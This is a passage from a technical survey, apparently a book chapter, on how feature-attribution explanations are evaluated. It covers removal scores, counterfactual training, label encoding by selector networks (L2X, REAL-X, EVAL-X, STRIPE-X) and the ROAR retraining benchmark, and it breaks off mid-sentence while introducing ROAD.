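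The experiment proves that a high removal score doesn't imply a good explanation of how a model processes complete texts. It doesn't show that the scores of ordinary classifiers are wrong. An ordinary classifier contains no case detector, and its reaction to a missing word may well reflect how it uses the word when it is present. How often this is true has to be measured, and can't be determined from a deliberately built counterexample.

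A defender could also object that the wrapper breaks the rules, because most benchmarks compare several explanations of one fixed model and an attribution method cannot install a wrapper. Hsia and colleagues reply that benchmarks exist to be optimised, and that optimising a good one produces real progress, as competition to reduce image classification errors did in computer vision. Their reply is strongest when the model can also be changed, for example when a developer advertises a model as easy to explain or researchers compare removal scores across models.

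Someone who suspects a wrapper could check the model's accuracy on the partial texts. If a classifier is right about most complete reviews, removing a random tenth of the words should not make it wrong about nearly all of them. Checks like this don't detect the milder problem that an ordinary model may react to damaged text in partly arbitrary ways.

### Why random initialisation matters

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) had already proposed a remedy for that problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but they disagree with the usual description of it. Hooker and colleagues, whose retraining test a later section covers, had argued that when accuracy falls after a removal, one can't tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the fall. Hase and colleagues answer that there is no ambiguity for a particular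 trained model, because someone replaced the features and the output changed. The altered input would have been familiar only if the model had been trained on different data, and it would then have been a different model.

Hase and colleagues base their own objection on people's expectation that an attribution shows what the model has learned to treat as evidence. They call an attribution that conveys something else "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. On unfamiliar inputs, the output depends heavily on factors unrelated to the data, such as the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the tendencies built into the model before training.

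Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. The explanation method replaces the word with BERT's mask token, so every altered input is the same lone mask token. That token never occurred in the sentiment training, so the model cannot have learned from the data what to output for it. Suppose two training runs both give "excellent" a probability of 0.98 of being positive, but give the mask token 0.50 and 0.90. The word's score, which is the drop in probability when it is masked, is then 0.48 in the first run and 0.08 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

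The argument is persuasive in this extreme case, where no training example resembles the altered input. But a long review with one word missing is much closer to the training data, and random initialisation also affects outputs on ordinary inputs. The main experiments measure accuracy and removal scores over ten training runs, so they give indirect evidence of how much any single explanation depends on the run.

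### Training on inputs with most words missing

The remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of every example to each training batch. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens and has the same label as the original. Hase and colleagues choose the tokens at random because computing a real explanation can take thousands of model evaluations, too many to repeat for every example during training. The training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets.

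To measure how unfamiliar the altered inputs were, they removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and recorded the loss of accuracy. They compared five removal rules on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with ten training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa:

- attention masking, as in the breast MRI comparison
- the mask token
- deletion
- a vector of zeros
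- averaging over replacements proposed by a language model, as Marg does

For ordinary models, attention masking and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Averaging over replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule, which is surprising because it is meant to keep the text natural. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the altered text is to the model. A fluent replacement can mislead a classifier because it looks like real evidence, whereas a mask token adds no new words.

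In tests with BERT on SNLI, counterfactual training improved accuracy on the altered inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly removed the differences between the four rules tested, though zero vectors and attention masking still differed by 2.23 points when 80 percent of the tokens were missing. Averaging over replacements took too much compute to include in training. Each model was tested with the same rule it was trained with, so the agreement does not show that training with one rule prepares a model for the others.

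### A search on both kinds of model

Hase and colleagues then looked for the explanations with the best scores, a year before Zhou and Shah's beam search. Their parallel local search works on a set of tokens of fixed size:

1. Choose a random set and compute its score.
2. Exchange a token in the set for one outside it, and repeat until the result is a set not yet tested.
3. Move to the new set only if it scores better.
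4. Stop after 100 evaluations, and take the best result from ten such runs.

Unlike TRACE, this search never accepts a worse result and instead starts from ten different points. It also optimises the set of each size separately, so the sets need not fit into one ranking.

The comparison gave every method about 1,000 forward and backward passes through a BERT classifier. The baseline, random search, tries random sets and keeps the best. The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points, first for ordinary models and then for models with counterfactual training. FEVER is about checking claims against documents, and Evidence Inference is about the results of clinical trials.

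| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 → 75.3 | 87.4 → 84.6 | 88.0 → 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 → 36.3 | 55.8 → 31.6 | 72.8 → 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 → 34.0 | 42.8 → 26.5 | 56.3 → 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 → 22.1 | 32.5 → 18.8 | 37.7 → 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 → 28.6 | 35.3 → 22.2 | 40.0 → 27.0 |

Parallel local search had the highest comprehensiveness in nine of the ten comparisons; LIME beat it on MultiRC after counterfactual training. Parallel local search was also the only method that consistently beat random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best. LIME lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so random search was itself a strong optimiser.

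The changes shown by the arrows matter more for the validity of the scores. Comprehensiveness fell in every cell, by up to 25 points. On SNLI, the sufficiency of random search also worsened by 16.9 points, while sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets. Hase and colleagues conclude that the metrics are easier to optimise when the test inputs are unfamiliar to the model, because feature sets that push its confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find. They warn against preferring ordinary models merely because their scores look better.

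Comprehensiveness may also fall because counterfactual training changes which words the model uses. Suppose an ordinary classifier relies on "great" and ignores "superb". During counterfactual training, "great" is often missing while the label stays positive, so the model learns to use "superb" as well. Removing "great" then has less effect because the model can still use "superb", and comprehensiveness drops. The table does not show how much of the fall comes from this change and how much from the removal of arbitrary reactions.

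### Which model the explanation describes

This may not matter to a developer who uses counterfactual training before release and deploys the resulting model, because the explanations then describe the model in use. The drawbacks are the 0.7-point loss in accuracy and the longer training. Hase and colleagues contrast this approach with EVAL-X, which trains a separate model just for the evaluation and so may not reveal whether an explanation is faithful to the original model.

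Retraining a model on masked inputs produces a new model, so an auditor who wants to explain a model already in use can't assume that a good explanation of the new model also fits the original. If the original relied only on "great", the auditor could wrongly report that it relied on "superb".

Random removal during training may not prepare a model for the removals in a test, which target the words an attribution ranks highest. Madsen and colleagues checked whether it did for their version of the training in 2023. They left half of each batch intact and masked a share of the tokens in the other half, with the share drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 percent. RoBERTa's average accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets did not fall, although training was sometimes unstable on two sets of artificial reasoning puzzles.

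When every token was masked, the ordinary models did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class, while the models trained with masks matched it. For partly masked texts, Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test that compares the network's internal activations with those for randomly masked validation texts. For the models trained with masks, the test almost never flagged the texts as unfamiliar, even when an attribution method had chosen the words to mask. The exceptions were a few datasets with every token masked. These results don't prove that there was no difference, because a test like this can miss one.

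Even when the model is familiar with masked inputs, the evaluation is not independent of the attribution method. On SST-2, the area between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for each method was 56.4 points for beam search, 51.6 for leave-one-out, 31.8 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for the gradient. Madsen and colleagues expected the methods that use masking to do best, because the model now supports masking. But their test also repeatedly masks the top words and recomputes the attribution, which for leave-one-out is nearly a greedy search for the best score.

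The advantage did not appear on one of the sets of reasoning puzzles, where integrated gradients scored 40.3, leave-one-out 40.2 and beam search 41.1. Madsen and colleagues also claim that masked training makes the explanations themselves more faithful, but they did not compare it with ordinary training, because they consider the score invalid for ordinarily trained models.

### A definition that includes the training

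Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this requirement into part of a definition. In the paper, published in August 2026, an attribution is faithful only relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. It must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of the interventions. If $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in an output's logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change implied by the scores, then $|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$.
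- **Validity:** the interventions belong to a kind that the model's training supported, so that it has trained on inputs altered in this way.

By this standard, no score obtained by deleting words from the input of an ordinary BERT classifier can establish faithfulness, because the validity condition fails. The definition also makes the removal rule explicit.

However, a literal reading of the conditions would not exclude the wrapper. Its detector did train on texts without the highlighted words. If an attribution credits a random set of words with the whole output, and removing them does bring the output to zero, the prediction matches the observation. A broader set of interventions, such as removing each word separately, would probably expose the mismatch. What the model learned to do with the altered inputs also matters. Counterfactual training teaches a classifier to make the best prediction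 from the remaining words, whereas the wrapper is designed to give a wrong answer.

The paper applies its definition to Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling-8B learns to restore masked tokens. The mask token therefore comes to represent missing information during pretraining, so no later adjustment is needed. This extends masked fine-tuning from small classifiers to a model that generates text.

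The developers use integrated gradients to attribute an output to the words of the prompt, with the mask token's vector as the reference. They describe the path from this vector to the word's own vector as a series of states the model was trained on, but only the two ends of the path occurred in training. Each position held either the mask token or an intact token, never a mixture of, say, 40 percent of one and 60 percent of the other. The gradients between the two ends are therefore computed on inputs that did not occur in training.

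Integrated gradients need not satisfy the agreement condition either. The paper defines the importance of a word as the change in output when the mask token replaces it, which is leave-one-out. In the three-word model, integrated gradients give A a score of 0.3, but removing A does not change the output, so the score is off by 0.3 as a prediction of the effect of removal.

The paper's scaling experiments answer a different question. They compare models with and without a layer that expresses the output as a sum of contributions from named concepts, such as topics or styles, plus a remainder. Four measures track how well this layer works:

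- whether it detects the right concepts in a text
- whether the labelled concepts and the unlabelled ones carry separate information
- how much of the output comes from concepts instead of the remainder
- whether each concept promotes words that fit its name

All four improved as training compute grew over three orders of magnitude. In Steerling-8B, concepts accounted for 87.6 percent of the output by the paper's measure, and a language model rated how well the promoted words matched the concept names at an average of 3.77 out of 5.

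These results support the claim that developers can build such structure into a model with only a modest loss in performance. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. A concept's score exactly matches the effect of removing it, because the output is the sum of the concepts' contributions. None of the four measures tests whether the scores for input words predict what happens when those words are masked. That test would be simple to run on Steerling-8B, since its training included masking words.

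## Explanations that reveal the label through the choice of features

Training a model on inputs with randomly missing words makes its outputs on them more meaningful. If the missing words are not random, the choice of what to remove can itself carry information. Suppose that every film review contains a full stop and a comma. A selector network processes the whole review and keeps only a full stop if it classifies the review as positive, or only a comma if negative. A second network trained on these selections learns that a full stop means positive, and its predictions become as accurate as the selector's. But the explanation is just a punctuation mark, which gives no reason for the prediction. The selection conveys the label regardless of what the selected features contain, which is called encoding.

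### Why joint training rewards a code

L2X, from 2018, and INVASE, from 2019, both train a selector together with a predictor. For an input $x$, the selector chooses a set of features $s$, and the predictor estimates the label $y$ from the masked input $m(x,s)$. In the general form that Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give for such methods, both networks maximise

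$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\big].$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and $R(s)$ grows with the number of features kept. INVASE penalises this number, while L2X fixes it in advance. After training, explaining an input takes a single pass through the selector, which is much faster than running LIME or SHAP.

The objective does not require the prediction to come from the content of the selected features. If a selection that supports the prediction through its content needs five words, and one that encodes the label needs only one, the second scores higher by $4\lambda$ when both lead to equally good predictions. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature. A picture of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels has 785 masks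 that keep at most one pixel, which is more than enough to assign a different mask to each of the ten digits. When the label is uncertain, different masks can represent different probabilities.

The mask network of Dabkowski and Gal also receives the class as an input, so it could produce a different mask shape for each class. But its classifier is fixed and cannot learn what the shapes mean, although some shapes may happen to affect its output. L2X and INVASE also train the predictor, so it can learn any code that links the choice of features to the label.

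The objective also rewards leaving out features that determine which other features are useful. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may mean that a heart scan best predicts survival, while a normal level may mean that a chest X-ray does. A selector can use the troponin level to decide which image to keep, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of image it receives. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature and prove that the objective favours omitting such features, because keeping them incurs a penalty without improving the prediction. The selected image is real evidence, but the explanation omits a test result that matters for every patient.

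### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains a new model, the evaluator, on inputs from which each feature is randomly removed with probability one half. Because the removal is random, the evaluator cannot learn to infer the label from which features are missing. With enough data and capacity, its output for any set of features approaches the true probability of the label given their values. The test then gives the evaluator the features that a selector chose.

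On the digits of the MNIST dataset, the evaluator's accuracy differed sharply from that of the methods' own predictors:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | **86.7%** |

L2X reached 96.0 percent with one pixel per image, often a black pixel in the background. An accuracy of 11.4 percent is about what always guessing the same digit would give. The set-up favoured very small selections, because Jethani and colleagues kept the setting that selected the fewest features while staying within 5 percent of the accuracy of a model that uses the whole image. No single pixel can identify a digit, so the table shows that the 96 percent came from the choice of pixel, but not how L2X would do with more pixels.

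### REAL-X trains on nearly the same score

REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method. It trains its predictor on random masks, exactly as EVAL-X trains its evaluator, and optimises only the selector against that predictor. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, the two networks cannot develop a code the way L2X's did. The control, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation technique but trains both networks jointly, so the gap between 56.9 and 86.7 percent comes from the separate training.

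REAL-X and EVAL-X are another example of a method paired with a closely related test. The REAL-X selector is trained to pick features from which a model trained on random masks can predict the label, and EVAL-X scores those selections with a second model trained in the same way on the same data. We would therefore expect REAL-X to score well even if its selections had no other merit.

Three further results in the paper depend less on this resemblance. One uses artificial data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others determine the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature every time, whereas INVASE selected it in 38 to 47 percent of cases and L2X in 24 to 62 percent, depending on the dataset. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7 percent of its choices, compared with at most 3.1 percent for INVASE.

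Because each dataset has only eleven features, Jethani and colleagues could also train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets and use these models in place of EVAL-X. REAL-X still came first on all three datasets, so its lead doesn't depend on errors that its predictor shares with EVAL-X. But the separate models estimate the same quantity as EVAL-X, so they cannot show whether that quantity is the right one.

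Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57. This tests plausibility, but that is relevant for a method meant to find the evidence for a diagnosis.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, repeated the artificial test and found that INVASE selected the eleventh feature about 51 percent of the time, L2X 58 percent and REAL-X 100 percent. They attribute INVASE's figure to its removal rule, which sets missing features to zero. The predictor can treat a zero in the eleventh position as a sign that the value was, say, positive, so the selector needs to keep the feature only in the half of cases where it is negative.

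Their own method trains both networks jointly but replaces removed values with random draws from the same feature's distribution, so that a replacement looks like an ordinary value. It also selected the eleventh feature 100 percent of the time. The proof that no information can leak requires that replacements fit the remaining features and that each feature is either kept or replaced entirely, but the method draws each replacement independently and blends it with the original value. Ellinson and colleagues found no leak even with strongly correlated features, although in theory a predictor could recognise implausible combinations of values.

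They also criticise REAL-X because its predictor has to handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially. On credit card records with artificial labels, REAL-X found 63, 79 and 48 percent of the important features in the three tasks with a switch, compared with 87, 96 and 87 percent for the new method. INVASE was perfect on one of the tasks without a switch, where the new method found only 67 percent.

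### Choosing words by their association with the label

EVAL-X catches codes that an evaluator cannot decode, but a selector could use one that the evaluator can already decode. *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, the paper with the wrapper that inflates comprehensiveness, tests this on film reviews in its second half.

Hsia and colleagues divided each word's frequency in training reviews with one label by its frequency in those with the other. To explain a prediction, they selected the words in the review with the highest ratios for the predicted label. The procedure uses nothing about the classifier except its prediction, and they count any such explanation as encoding. Jethani and colleagues had not said how large a drop in accuracy reveals a code, so Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at 10 percent.

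The classifier, a BERT model, was right about 92.5 percent of the reviews. The evaluator, also BERT, had the following accuracy on the selected words:

| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

With 10 words, the average was just inside the limit, but it varied by about 5 points between training runs of the evaluator, so some runs would have flagged the selection. With 100 words, the evaluator nearly matched the classifier.

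Hsia and colleagues point out that someone with access to the evaluator can reveal the predicted label with one word, by trying the words of a review until the evaluator returns that label for one of them. The evaluator's accuracy then equals the classifier's. Someone without access can train copies of the evaluator, because the training procedure is simple and uses the classifier's own training data. When four copies voted on the words, the real evaluator's accuracy was 84.0 percent with one word, 80.0 percent with 10 and 91.0 percent with 100.

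The search works partly because accuracy does not depend on the evaluator's confidence. If the evaluator gives a full stop a 50.1 percent probability of being positive and a comma 49.9 percent, its predictions from the original punctuation code count as correct. The logarithm of the probability would expose this, because it would be about −0.69, the same as for a coin toss. It would not help if the evaluator were confidently wrong about some meaningless word.

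### Is this cheating?

Selecting a word because of a quirk in the evaluator is clearly cheating, but selecting words strongly associated with a label is a harder case. If the selection contains "superb" and "moving", an evaluator that never trained on the selector's choices can infer that the review is probably positive. Jethani and colleagues wanted features whose values predict the label, and these words do. Hsia and colleagues remark that EVAL-X is less about explaining the model than about justifying the label.

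The words are fair evidence for a label, but they don't show how the classifier arrived at it. Any classifier that made the same prediction would get the same words, including one that judged reviews by their length. The method also shows only words that support the prediction. For a review that calls the photography superb and the plot dull, it shows "superb" if the prediction is positive and "dull" if it is negative, so it can find support for a wrong prediction too.

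In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) formally separate the two aims. An explanation of the data should predict the labels in the data, and an explanation of a model should predict the labels that the model outputs. An evaluator can be trained on either set of labels, but even one trained on the model's outputs can credit a word that the model ignores, as in the earlier example of "hot" and "air".

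### A definition of encoding

Hsia and colleagues define encoding by how someone produced the explanation. Puli and colleagues define it by the information that the selection adds. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 if the method selected exactly that set. The explanation encodes if, for selections and values $a$ that occur with positive probability,

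$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a .$$

An explanation encodes the label if knowing that the method selected these features helps predict the label even after their values are taken into account. For example, a selector can reveal its prediction for a review by choosing a full stop, even though the full stop itself contains no information about the review.

Puli and colleagues give an example with three features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $x_3 = 1$, the label equals $x_1$ with probability 0.9. If $x_3 = 0$, it equals $x_2$ with probability 0.9. The explanation shows $x_1$ in the first case and $x_2$ in the second, but never $x_3$, which determines which of them is shown. Among all inputs with $x_1 = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. Among those inputs for which the explanation shows $x_1$, the probability is 0.9. The explanation is therefore encoding, because the choice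 of feature gives information about the label beyond the feature's value.

The definition also covers words that a method chooses for their association with the label. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a method might recognise from "not great" that the review is negative, and then show "terrible" because that word is more strongly associated with negative reviews. "Terrible" describes the day, but knowing that the method chose it makes it a better predictor of the label.

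This standard is hard to meet because many methods examine the whole input but show only a few features. They encode whenever the hidden features influence the choice and add information about the label. Puli and colleagues construct a model whose highest attention weights encode in this way, even though no selector was trained to do so.

### Which scores detect it

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector if only explanations that don't encode can get its best possible value. A strong detector must rank every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

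ROAR, which retrains a model after removing the selected features, isn't even a weak detector. In the example, removing $x_1$ when $x_3 = 1$, and $x_2$ when $x_3 = 0$, leaves nothing that predicts the label, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. The version of FRESH that Puli and colleagues analyse, which deletes the features instead of masking them, isn't a weak detector either. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns of a related problem, that retrained evaluators can reward methods that encode the label in the locations of removed features.

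EVAL-X is a weak detector if it uses the average log-probability of the label and the evaluator's probabilities are correct. It gives the following scores in the example:

| Features shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ and whichever of $x_1$, $x_2$ it points to | No | **−0.33** |
| $x_1$ if $x_3 = 1$, otherwise $x_2$ | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always $x_1$ | No | −0.61 |
| Always $x_3$ | No | −0.69 |

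The explanation that scores highest under EVAL-X doesn't encode, but it shows two features. If an explanation may show only one, the encoding explanation scores highest, so EVAL-X isn't a strong detector of encoding. Such limits are common because people want short explanations.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty for encoding. ENCODE-METER, written $\phi$, is the mutual information between the label and the indicator $E_v$ given the selected values, averaged over the explanations that occur. It is zero exactly when nothing encodes. The new score is

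$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi ,$$

and Puli and colleagues set $\alpha = 20$ throughout. In the example, $\phi$ is about 0.10 for the encoding explanation, so its score falls from −0.44 to about −2.48, well below all the others.

The theorem that STRIPE-X is a strong detector requires a large enough $\alpha$, and weaker encoding requires a larger one. An explanation that encodes on only a few inputs could therefore still score well with $\alpha = 20$. The goal of strong detection can also be questioned, because a strong detector has to score "always $x_3$", which by itself gives no information about the label, above an explanation that shows the feature that matters but omits the switch. Someone who needs a short explanation might reasonably choose the one that omits the switch.

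### Tests on pictures and on Llama 3

For a test with real images, Puli and colleagues divided each picture into four patches. The colour on the left decided which of two animal photographs on the right set the label. They compared two explanations that don't encode with three that do:

| Patches shown | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the photograph it points to | No | **0.69** | **−0.34** | **−0.38** |
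| Always the bottom right photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the likely label | Yes | **0.69** | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The photograph the colour points to, without the colour | Yes | **0.69** | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Higher scores are better in every column. ROAR gives two encoding explanations the top score but ranks the position code last, because that code leaves the real evidence in the picture. EVAL-X ranks the right explanation first but ranks two encoding explanations above the fixed photograph. Only STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

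When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the photograph without the colour on every image, so its choice of patch encoded information about the label. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which REAL-X always found the switch, because there it could keep several features. When only one patch is allowed, the photograph is more predictive than the colour, which predicts nothing alone. EVAL-X also scores the photograph higher, so using it to test REAL-X would not expose the encoding.

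STRIPE-X needs an evaluator and another model that estimates how predictable each selection is, and errors in either can change the score. Puli and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator wrongly predicts with certainty from two features that are pure noise. A method that shows one of them for each label then gets a perfect EVAL-X score.

Puli and colleagues also applied their score, STRIPE-X, to explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each review described a day and a film with one adjective each, for example "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". A second sentence was either a confirmation of this or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment and for all the words it had based its answer on. The explanations scored −2.78, while any explanation that doesn't encode should score at least −0.69.

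The cause was visible without the score. In more than 70 percent of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. In the example, it listed "hollow", but when the researchers changed only the second sentence, it listed "resplendent" instead. The second sentence affected the selection even though it was not in the explanation.

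## Retraining the model on inputs with features removed

EVAL-X trains its evaluator on inputs with randomly removed features. An older test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), trains new models on inputs from which features chosen by an attribution method have been removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Retraining is meant to ensure that a drop in accuracy comes from lost evidence and not from unfamiliar inputs.

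### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new model of the same design, from random initial weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in favour of the heatmap.

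Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 and three datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels and trained five models in each condition. They needed 540 altered datasets to cover 18 attribution methods and a second version of the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels.

Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image lowered the original network's ImageNet accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images, since training on them reduced the drop to about 13 points.

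The table gives the accuracy in percent after removing the top 90 percent of pixels, so lower is better:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | **8.34** | 12.40 |
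| VarGrad | **10.41** | 15.69 | **9.23** |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking and an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Hooker and colleagues report this for every removal level, but in their own figures guided backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking when only 10 percent of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse. On Birdsnap, new models trained without the 90 percent of pixels it ranked highest reached 65.02 percent accuracy, close to the 66.65 percent for intact images.

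The two successful methods also average over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. In the table, both use the plain gradient.

### The new model can rely on other evidence

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model they test isn't the one the heatmap describes. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may remain elsewhere in the image.

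The second possibility can make a correct attribution fail the evaluation. Suppose features 1 and 2 are exact copies of the label, feature 3 is a coin toss, and the model uses only feature 1. A correct attribution gives feature 1 all the credit and leaves the other two tied at zero, so its ranking may put the coin toss second.

| Ranking | Correct for this model? | Accuracy after removing one feature | Accuracy after removing two |
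|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes, if the tie falls this way | 100% | 50% |
| 2, 1, 3 | No | 100% | 50% |

After feature 1 is removed, the new model learns to use feature 2. The third ranking places a feature that the original model ignores at the top, yet it scores as well as the second ranking and better than the first.

Hooker and colleagues expect redundancy to cause a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed, which is one reason they test several removal levels. This drop reveals redundancy in the data, but the first ranking still gets the worse score. They concede that ROAR can fail for algorithms that don't use some of their inputs, such as a decision stump, but consider deep networks safe because all features can contribute to their predictions. Cai and colleagues disagree because a trained network isn't guaranteed to use every relevant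 feature.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually carry redundant information. If a heatmap marks scattered pixels for removal, a new network can recover what is missing from their neighbours, whereas a smooth heatmap leads to the removal of whole regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Smoothing the heatmaps from its own method, InputIBA, raised their ROAR performance to about the level of the best methods, although smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) therefore recommends reporting the smoothness of the attributions alongside the score. Smoothness may also have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which appeared to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered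 pixels.

### Hooker and colleagues' artificial example

To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, four of which contain a signal that determines the label. All 16 also contain the same random noise in different amounts. They fitted a linear model and tested a ranking that puts the 12 features without signal first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed these features without retraining, but when they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR.

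But the original model does use those features. With a signal $s$ and shared noise $n$, a version with three features shows why:

$$x_1 = n + s, \qquad x_2 = n + 2s, \qquad x_3 = n .$$

Of all the linear models that recover $s$ exactly, the one with the smallest weights is

$$f = \frac{x_2 - x_3}{2} = s .$$

The original model ignores $x_1$ and uses $x_3$ to cancel the noise. If $x_3$ is replaced by its average, the output becomes $s + n/2$ and the predictions get worse. A retrained model can use $x_2 - x_1 = s$ instead and predict just as well. ROAR therefore rates $x_3$ as unimportant. The data do contain enough information without $x_3$, but the rating is wrong for the original model, which gives $x_3$ as much weight as $x_2$.

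*GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction for real images between deletion curves, which measure one particular model, and ROAR, which indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

### The shape of the removed region can reveal the class

Retraining can also let the model use label information encoded in the position of the removed pixels. Suppose a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, and ROAR covers it with a flat colour. The retrained model can then classify the picture by the position of the flat patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

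Rong, Leemann and colleagues use this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) and separate the two sources of information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. The mutual information $I(C; x')$ is the number of bits that the altered image provides about the class. One can add up what the image and the mask jointly provide by starting with either of them:

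$$I(C; M) + I(C; x' \mid M) = I(C; x') + I(C; M \mid x') .$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(C; x') = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{pixel values}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask shape}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}} .$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained model can reach. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit of information means that the best classifier's accuracy is between 75 and 89 percent. The test should measure the first term on the right. The last term is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If a fixed colour marks the removed pixels, the mask is visible in the image and this term is zero, so everything the mask's shape reveals counts towards the result.

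In the left-or-right example with a plain background, the remaining pixel values provide 0 bits and the mask provides 1. If the patch is filled with a flat colour that differs from the background, the mitigator is 0 and the new model can be right every time. If the patch blends perfectly into the background, the image no longer shows where the object was, so the mitigator is 1 bit, the total is 0, and the model has to guess.

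Rong and colleagues measured how much the masks reveal about the class by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for one trained on the full images. A small network could also identify, almost without error, which pixels had been replaced with a fixed colour. High accuracy after ROAR therefore doesn't show that a heatmap missed the evidence, because the mask's outline may have revealed the class.

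### ROAD fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels

The remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the replaced pixels hard to recognise. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

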